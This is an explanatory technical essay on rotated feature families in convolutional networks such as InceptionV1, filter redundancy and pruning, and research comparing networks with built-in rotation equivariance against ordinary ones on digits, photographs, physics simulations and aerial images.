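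InceptionV1 stores each neuron's weights separately, so it doesn't benefit from this reduction. Only someone who writes the circuit down or designs a new network can use it. The starting figure of 2,500 doesn't describe what the network stores either, because the displayed kernels combine two steps. Olah and colleagues explain that the first step passes everything through a small number of channels, so the displayed weights can't all vary independently.

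Learned kernels also repeat in a way unrelated to rotation. Guth and Ménard trained VGG-11 networks with 7×7 kernels on ImageNet and found that the kernels were smooth and consisted mostly of a few basic patterns (*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, 2024). These patterns were nearly the same in every layer except the first. They also barely changed with smaller kernels, other collections of photographs, or even random labels.

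Guth and Ménard then built a network in which these patterns were fixed and training adjusted only how channels combine. The network recovered most of the original performance. As a hypothetical example, if six patterns were enough for the curve circuit, each kernel would need six numbers instead of 25, and the ten basic kernels would need 60 instead of 250.

A layer can keep all its detectors and still have fewer independent weights. *Exploiting the Redundancy in Convolutional Filters for Parameter Reduction* (2019) proposes a layer with primary and secondary filters. A penalty during training keeps the primary filters linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. The secondary filters are learned weighted sums of the primary ones. This resembles steering, except that training finds the weights and the new filters needn't be rotated copies. The design is based on the assumption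 that the network needs some redundancy among its filters to perform well, even if it doesn't need a separate set of weights for each.

Building rotation into a network doesn't remove all the repetition either, so further savings are possible beyond sharing weights between rotated copies. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) examined a network whose layers share weights between quarter turns, trained on rotated handwritten digits. If one of its filters looks the same after a quarter turn, its four rotated copies produce identical feature maps. The weights that read those maps then receive identical training signals, so they stay identical if they start out the same. Filters without this symmetry also tended to become correlated, and the redundancy grew during training.

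### Learning one shape many times

The waste is clearest in learning. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that convolutional networks often learn the same filter in several orientations, and suggests that sharing weights between orientations would free capacity for other things. Theodosis and Ba (2022) say it is wasteful to use computing resources to learn an equivariance that we already know an application needs.

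An earlier method shows how large the cost can be. Sparse coding describes an image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary:

z ≈ Σ_i x_i w_i

Here z is the image, each w_i is a small picture in the dictionary, and most of the coefficients x_i are close to zero. When the images are photographs, the dictionary fills up with similar edge detectors at different positions, sizes and orientations.

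Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, replaced the dictionary with a single template u. Every element is a transformed copy of it:

w = translate(rotate(scale(u)))

The program picks each copy's position, angle, and horizontal and vertical scale at random before training. During training, it compares the rebuilt image with the original and traces the error back through every transformation to the template, so all the copies contribute to learning the same template. The template started as random values and became a Gabor filter, a short striped pattern that fades out toward its borders and detects oriented edges.

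The researchers compared the single-template model with ordinary sparse coding on CIFAR-10, training both on 5,000 images with dictionaries of 500 to 4,000 elements. On new images, the single-template model often needed only about half as many coefficients for the same reconstruction error. It also trained in about 10 minutes rather than a few hours. In another test, 100 images were more than enough for it to learn the edge filter. The larger ordinary dictionaries had so little data that many of their elements were copies of whole training images.

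These savings are larger than we should expect for curve detectors. Most of the repetition in an ordinary dictionary comes from edges at different positions, and convolution already removes that by applying the same kernels everywhere. Bergstra and colleagues didn't measure the gain from rotation alone. They also specified the transformations in advance and tested edges rather than curves. Their comparison favours the single template because the ordinary dictionaries had too few images to learn from.

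A ReLU neuron passes back no training signal when its output is zero, so its weights change only in cases where it fires. In the trained network, 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases. Examples of left-bulging curves therefore do little to improve the detector for right-bulging ones. If ten detectors shared one template, the template would learn from all their examples. Random errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of independent examples, so ten times as many would make the errors about 3.2 times smaller.

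InceptionV1's training set probably wasn't short of curves. Mixed3b applies each neuron at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so at a rate of 11%, 3b:379 would fire about 86 times in an average photograph. That makes roughly 100 million firings in each pass through the more than one million training photographs, though many are weak or similar to one another. The repeated learning is more likely to be a handicap when images are scarce.

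### Removing filters from trained networks

Researchers can test for redundancy by pruning a trained network, which means removing parts of it, and measuring how much worse it performs. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) repeatedly removed the filter whose loss reduced accuracy the least. Removing 102 of the 256 filters in the second layer of AlexNet lowered accuracy from 57% to 54%.

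To see which filters pruning had removed, the researchers sorted the 256 filters by eye into 30 groups, based on the nine image patches that activated each filter most. Pruning tended to leave at least one filter in each group. The first filters removed were mostly colour filters rather than shape filters. Colour filters made up 14 of the first 20 removed in this layer and 17 of the first 20 in the layer before it.

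This is evidence that the layer contained redundant filters, but not that rotated copies are redundant. Abbasi-Asl and Yu grouped filters that respond to similar patterns and didn't test whether any filter in a group was a rotated version of another. Also, although average accuracy dropped only slightly, about half of the 1,000 image categories lost more than three percentage points after they pruned the second layer. Losing one orientation could similarly do serious harm to a few categories and have little effect on the rest.

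Some redundancy may be useless. *RePr* (2018) reports that even small networks without spare capacity learn redundant filters, and attributes this partly to ineffective training. Its method removes some filters, trains the rest, then restores the removed filters with new weights and continues training. This improved performance across a variety of tasks and networks. The presence of a filter in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the filter is necessary, and this applies to the ten curve detectors too.

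Methods that look for filters with similar weights would probably miss rotated copies. In the earlier example with four detectors, suppose that only A and C, the kernels between equal and opposite orientations, are nonzero. The full 0-degree detector takes input from the early detectors for 0 and 180 degrees, while the full 90-degree detector takes input from those for 90 and 270. They have no inputs in common, so the cosine similarity of their weights is 0, although one is an exact rotated copy of the other. To find the resemblance, a program has to rotate the kernels and reorder the input channels before comparing the weights.

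Neither study tests curve detectors. The removal test proposed for the gap-filling features would also work here, with one curve detector removed instead. If the other neurons carry the same information and later layers use it, the circle detectors' responses to arcs should hardly change. If the detector is needed, the responses should fall mainly for arcs near its preferred orientation. ImageNet accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because removing one neuron out of 480 might barely affect it in either case. It would also help to retrain the network after removing the neuron, since the remaining detectors could then shift to cover the missing orientation.

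### What the copies save the reader

The repetition helps people who are trying to understand the network. Olah and colleagues compare reading a neural network to working out what a computer program does from its compiled code. An equivariant family is like a piece of code that the compiler has pasted into many places. A reader who recognises the copies needs to understand only one of them.

The hand-written version of the curve circuit has around 50,000 weights. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah says that equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave the equivalent of about 1,000 weights. The connection between two families of ten accounts for only a tenfold reduction, so the larger figure must depend on other families or other symmetries. In *Curve Circuits*, the hand-written detectors respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do,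 which is some evidence that such a short description captures the main calculation.

Convolution spares researchers much more work of the same kind. In a brain, separate neurons detect the same feature at different places in the visual field. Olah and colleagues point out that a convolutional network needs only one neuron where a brain has tens of thousands of shifted copies. They hope that building more symmetry into the architecture could make early vision another ten times simpler to understand.

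With learned copies, the reader first has to find the family, which Olah and colleagues say can take a lot of work. The copies may also differ. Suppose one of the ten detectors has an extra input that makes it respond to fur. A reader who studies one detector at random and assumes the others match it has a 90% chance of missing the exception. If they pick the unusual one, they may wrongly conclude that all ten respond to fur.

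It is safer to use the template as a prediction. The reader can rotate it to each detector's preferred orientation, subtract it from that detector's learned weights, and look at what remains. Small differences spread over the whole kernel could come from the pixel grid, but a large weight from an unexpected neuron would need its own explanation. This takes more work than reading one detector, but much less than reading all ten from scratch.

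## What happens when rotation is built into the network?

The rotational symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate, but designers can make it exact by forcing a network to use rotated copies of its features. Researchers can use such a network to test their account of the natural families. If curves are worth detecting at every angle, the copied features should include curve detectors. Researchers can also compare the network with an ordinary one to see whether the copies help.

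### A layer with four rotations

An ordinary convolutional layer applies each kernel at every position. Cohen and Welling's group convolution also applies it at several angles. In a layer with four rotations, each stored kernel produces four feature maps, one for each quarter turn, and these turns are exact on the pixel grid.

If the input is a colour image, the layer simply rotates the template's kernels by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and applies all four versions. The next layer receives its channels in groups of four, so its templates need four kernels for every group. To make the next copy of a template, the layer rotates all four kernels by a quarter turn and also moves each one to the next channel in the group. With s for the number of quarter turns, R for one quarter turn, d for the group and r for the orientation within it, the response is

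z_s(p) = b + Σ_d Σ_r Σ_u K_{d, r−s}(R^{−s}u) · x_{d,r}(p + u)

where r − s wraps around after four. These are the sixteen kernels of the idealised curve circuit, except that the layer stores only A, B, C and D and generates the other twelve. The four copies also share one bias. Like the single template of Bergstra and colleagues, each stored template learns from all its copies at once.

This tying is easy to get wrong. Olah and colleagues recall that in 2012 researchers often made mistakes at the whiteboard when working out how rotated and shifted features should connect. Group theory gives the correct rule for any group of transformations.

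*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) illustrates three kinds of kernel for a network with rotation built in. The first turns the plain image into groups of four maps, the second connects groups to groups, and the third merges each group into a single map without an orientation. InceptionV1 learned counterparts of all three, in its circuits for high-low frequency detectors, curves and circles.

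Cohen and Welling tested the method on handwritten digits at random angles. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of them, and a version with four rotations misclassified 2.28%. A third version misclassified 3.21%. It kept only the strongest of the four responses after every layer, which made its features invariant from the start. It probably did worse than the second version because invariant features lose information about how the parts are arranged.

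Four rotations also helped with upright photographs, reducing one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 9.44% to 8.84%. Adding mirrored copies reduced it to 7.59%. The networks in these comparisons have roughly the same number of weights, but the tied ones do more computation, which could explain some of the improvement. For example, a layer with 20 ordinary neurons that reads 20 channels has as many weights as a tied layer with 10 templates that reads 10 groups of four, but the tied layer produces 40 feature maps and does four times as many multiplications.

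A designer can also leave part of the weight sharing to training. In *Learning Symmetries via Weight-Sharing with Doubly Stochastic Tensors* (2024), the layers learn how to rearrange a template's weights to make each copy. When trained on rotated digits, they learned rearrangements that looked much like those of a group convolution with four rotations. This shows that training can find the right relation between copies, but because the design required shared weights, it doesn't show that training would produce copies without that requirement.

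### Sixteen copies in a model like InceptionV1

In 2020 Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In mixed3b they found counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1:

- curve detectors
- boundary detectors, which use several cues to find the edges of objects
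- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur that parts in a particular way

They suggest that this can be seen as a successful prediction. Researchers who interpret networks by looking at them always risk fooling themselves, but here the researchers could tell from their account of one network what to expect in another.

The architecture guaranteed part of the result before training began. Any feature with an orientation had to appear in the half with copies, 16 times at evenly spaced angles. The complete families in this model are therefore no evidence about families that form without built-in rotation. Training determined only the content of the templates. It could have filled them with unfamiliar features, and the fact that it didn't is some evidence for the 2020 account.

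The four families are not equally strong evidence. Researchers had already found curve detectors in many vision models, so finding them again was not very surprising. Oriented fur is a more specific prediction, but both models learned from ImageNet, which has many photographs of furry animals. The match may therefore reflect the training images more than the symmetry.

The comparison also relies on visual judgment. Olah and colleagues didn't count the matches and failures or measure tuning curves, though they published all the model's features, so readers can look for templates that resemble nothing in InceptionV1. A motivated observer will usually find a few familiar-looking templates among many. In a stronger test, people would sort features from both models into families without knowing which model each feature came from.

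The model's test accuracy was "abysmal", which Olah and colleagues attribute to having made no effort to tune it. The finding about features still stands. If anything, the templates' appearance in such a poor classifier suggests that they are easy to learn. But the experiment can't show that a network with forced copies recognises objects well, or whether the copies caused the low accuracy.

### Covering the angles between the copies

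Sixteen copies are 22.5 degrees apart, but a curve in a photograph can be at any angle. Whether the family handles the angles in between depends on the width of the tuning curves relative to their spacing. The table gives the summed response of an evenly spaced family with Gaussian tuning curves that each peak at 1.

| Standard deviation of the tuning curve | Total for a curve at a preferred orientation | Total for a curve halfway between two |
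|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the spacing | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Half the spacing | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Equal to the spacing | 2.51 | 2.51 |

A curve whose orientation falls between those of two detectors barely activates either one if their tuning is narrow. With wide tuning, the detectors' total response is the same at every angle, and the relative strengths of neighbouring responses indicate the curve's exact orientation.

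Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Rotation Group Equivariant Network Inspired by Neural Population Coding*, built bell-shaped tuning curves into a group convolution. A kernel comes from a few weights, each with its own learned position and orientation. The layer produces the bell shape by spreading each weight over the neighbouring positions and orientations with a Gaussian. The researchers calculated how far the layer departs from equivariance when the input turns by an arbitrary angle, and found that the relative error stayed below 0.0001 once the Gaussian's standard deviation exceeded the spacing between copies.

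By this criterion, ten evenly spaced curve detectors would need a standard deviation of 36 degrees. The detectors in InceptionV1 are probably narrower, judging by 3b:379. The criterion is strict, though, because the idealised family of ten was also narrower and could still reproduce a detector at an angle in between almost perfectly.

On randomly rotated digits, Chen and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first dozen copies. The error was 2.72% with four orientations, 1.64% with eight, 1.25% with twelve and 1.10% with twenty. Gaussians with widths of about one spacing worked best, and wider ones did worse, probably because they blur the features. Because the blur builds up from layer to layer, the researchers used ordinary four-rotation layers in deeper networks, put a bell-shaped layer only at the end, and added a penalty for departures from equivariance.

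They trained these deeper networks on images at just two angles, 0 and 135 degrees, and tested them at random angles. Quarter turns of those two angles give all eight multiples of 45 degrees. On 100 classes from ImageNet, one ordinary network reached 54.6% accuracy, the four-rotation version 72.4% and the version with the bell-shaped layer 72.8%. In a second design, based on ResNet, the ordinary network reached 57.8%, the four-rotation version 50.8% and the version with the bell-shaped layer 72.3%. Tied weights alone therefore don't guarantee good results at angles between the copies.

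### Does tying the weights pay?

An ordinary network can learn a symmetry from examples, so built-in copies might stop being useful once there is enough data. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), using a physics problem with an exact symmetry. Several solid objects fall and collide in a simulation. The network receives their shapes and positions at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way.

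The researchers compared a standard transformer with one that has this symmetry built in. They varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. The best loss L, the mean squared error of the predicted positions, fell with the budget C roughly as

L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one

At every level of computation tested, the equivariant model's loss was about half the standard transformer's. According to these formulas, the standard transformer would need about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant model trained with 10¹⁸ operations.

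That advantage may not hold on real hardware. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations in an idealised way, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. Their equivariant model used the processors less efficiently because it performs many small operations. In the worst case, the slower training would cancel most of the saving.

With a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations and less data, the gap between the two models widened. But the standard transformer caught up when the researchers randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored its training scenes and trained it on them thousands of times. So on this task, built-in symmetry saved data only compared with a model trained without such transformations.

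Built-in equivariance has had mixed results in other fields. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that equivariant layers often run slowly on standard hardware and that several groups found them hard to train. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, has no built-in rotation symmetry because its developers found it unnecessary.

### Photographs

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, made the most direct comparison for images. They rebuilt ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, with four rotations in every layer, then trained the original and rebuilt versions on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images. When both started from random weights, the rebuilt version was more accurate on all nine datasets, by an average of 10.3 percentage points, with a sixth of the parameters.

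The tied network's advantage shrank by about 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in the number of images. A line through the nine results reaches zero at about 267,000 images. When both networks were trained on ImageNet first, the ordinary network was 2.8 points better on average. This fits the idea that a network can learn its own rotated copies if it trains on enough photographs. But the tied network also had far fewer parameters, which is more likely to be a handicap with a million images than with a few thousand.

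The difference in size may also explain part of the gain on small collections, where a large network can memorise its examples. With a much smaller ConvNeXt design, the gain fell from 11.8 to 4.8 points.

Surprisingly, the largest gain, 27.9 points, was for photographs of aircraft, which are nearly all upright. Microscope images of tissue, which have no natural way up, gained only 1.9 points. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the amount of data and not on the symmetry of the images. Results from nine collections can't fully separate these causes, since the aircraft collection is one of the smallest and the tissue collection is the largest. Still, the aircraft result shows that the benefit can be large even when images are upright, as one would expect if the copies mainly help with small parts such as edges and curves.

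| Accuracy from random initial weights | Aircraft | Scenes | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 29.1% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
| Ordinary network, training images randomly turned | 16.0% | 25.1% | 82.5% |
| Four rotations, invariant output features | 48.6% | 27.7% | 84.4% |
| Four rotations, orientation kept for the classifier | 57.0% | 38.5% | 85.0% |

Randomly rotating the training images made the ordinary network worse, whereas similar transformations had helped in the physics task, where all orientations are equally valid. Test photographs are mostly upright, so a network that trains on sideways ones has to learn about views that rarely appear in the test.

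### Why full symmetry can hurt

A network that is fully invariant to rotation gives the same output for a picture and its upside-down version, so it can't distinguish a 6 from a 9 or use the fact that the sky is usually at the top. This hurt performance on the scene photographs in the table, where the invariant network did eight points worse than the ordinary one, while the version that kept the orientations did nearly three points better.

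The better version is equivariant up to its final classifier, which can weight the four orientations differently. The classifier can therefore learn to count a feature as evidence for a class only when the feature is the right way up. Hölzl and colleagues checked this by replacing the classifier's separate weights for the four orientations with their average. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.2 points in networks trained from scratch and 4.9 points in those pretrained on ImageNet.

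*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) reports invariant networks that match or beat equivariant ones on several benchmarks with half or a third of the parameters, and concludes that invariant classification doesn't require oriented features. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible if orientation is worth keeping only when it helps to identify the object. The benchmarks include deliberately rotated images and satellite pictures, whose overall orientation carries little information about the class.

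Strong rotational symmetry suits aerial photographs because ships and cars can point in any direction. A detector must also predict each object's direction. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* compares an ordinary detector with two versions that have eight rotations built in. One is only approximately equivariant because of how it reduces resolution. If a layer keeps every second row and column of a grid with an even number of each, it keeps different points after a quarter turn. The strict version avoids this by first using an extra layer to make the number of rows and columns odd.

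| | Ordinary | Approximate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 52.3 million | 15.3 million | 18.1 million |
| Score on DOTA-v1.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Score on DOTA-v1.5 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| Score on DIOR-R | 66.9 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Images per second | – | 38.2 | 25.4 |

The scores are mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The strict version scored best on all three collections, but by small margins, and it ran a third slower than the approximate one. Its extra layer probably didn't cause the better scores, since adding the same layer to the ordinary detector didn't help.

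Training could loosen the symmetry in the approximate version, but the network's equivariance error fell as it learned to detect objects in aerial images. The training objective didn't measure that error. In earlier classification experiments by Edixhoven and colleagues, by contrast, the error fell in shallow layers but sometimes rose in deeper ones.

### Which layers to tie

The pattern that Edixhoven and colleagues found resembles the one InceptionV1 learns without built-in rotation, where rotated families are common in early layers and less common in later ones. Olah and colleagues suggested that designers could use these learned families to decide which symmetries to build into which layers. For a classifier of upright photographs, that would mean tying the weights of rotated copies in the early layers but not in the later ones.

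*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) tried something close to this with vision transformers. It tied the weights for quarter turns and mirror images in the first half of the network and used ordinary layers in the second half. In one version, the tied half passes on its oriented features, so the later layers can use the fact that a picture is upright. In the other, it passes on only invariant features.

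| ImageNet accuracy | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| First half tied, invariant features passed on | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| First half tied, oriented features passed on | 85.0% | 84.5% |

Passing on the oriented features worked best at both model sizes. The larger model needed only 61% as many arithmetic operations as the ordinary transformer, but it ran just 16% faster because its smaller calculations use the hardware less efficiently. But on randomly rotated test images, the version that passes on oriented features lost more than 13 points of accuracy, about as much as the ordinary transformer, while the invariant version lost none.

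These results also limit what we can conclude from the break-even point of 267,000 images. ImageNet is several times larger, yet tying the early layers did no harm there. The two studies used different kinds of network, but Hölzl and colleagues tied every layer up to the classifier, which may have done more harm than tying only the early ones.

It is less clear that the rotated copies themselves improve accuracy. Transformers with only mirror symmetry in the first half did just as well (85.0%) as those that also had quarter turns (84.5%). Adding the rotations mainly saved computation. InceptionV1 suggests a mixed design, with rotated copies in the early layers and mirrored pairs in the middle ones. Nordström and colleagues didn't test this design, because they used the same eight transformations in every tied layer.
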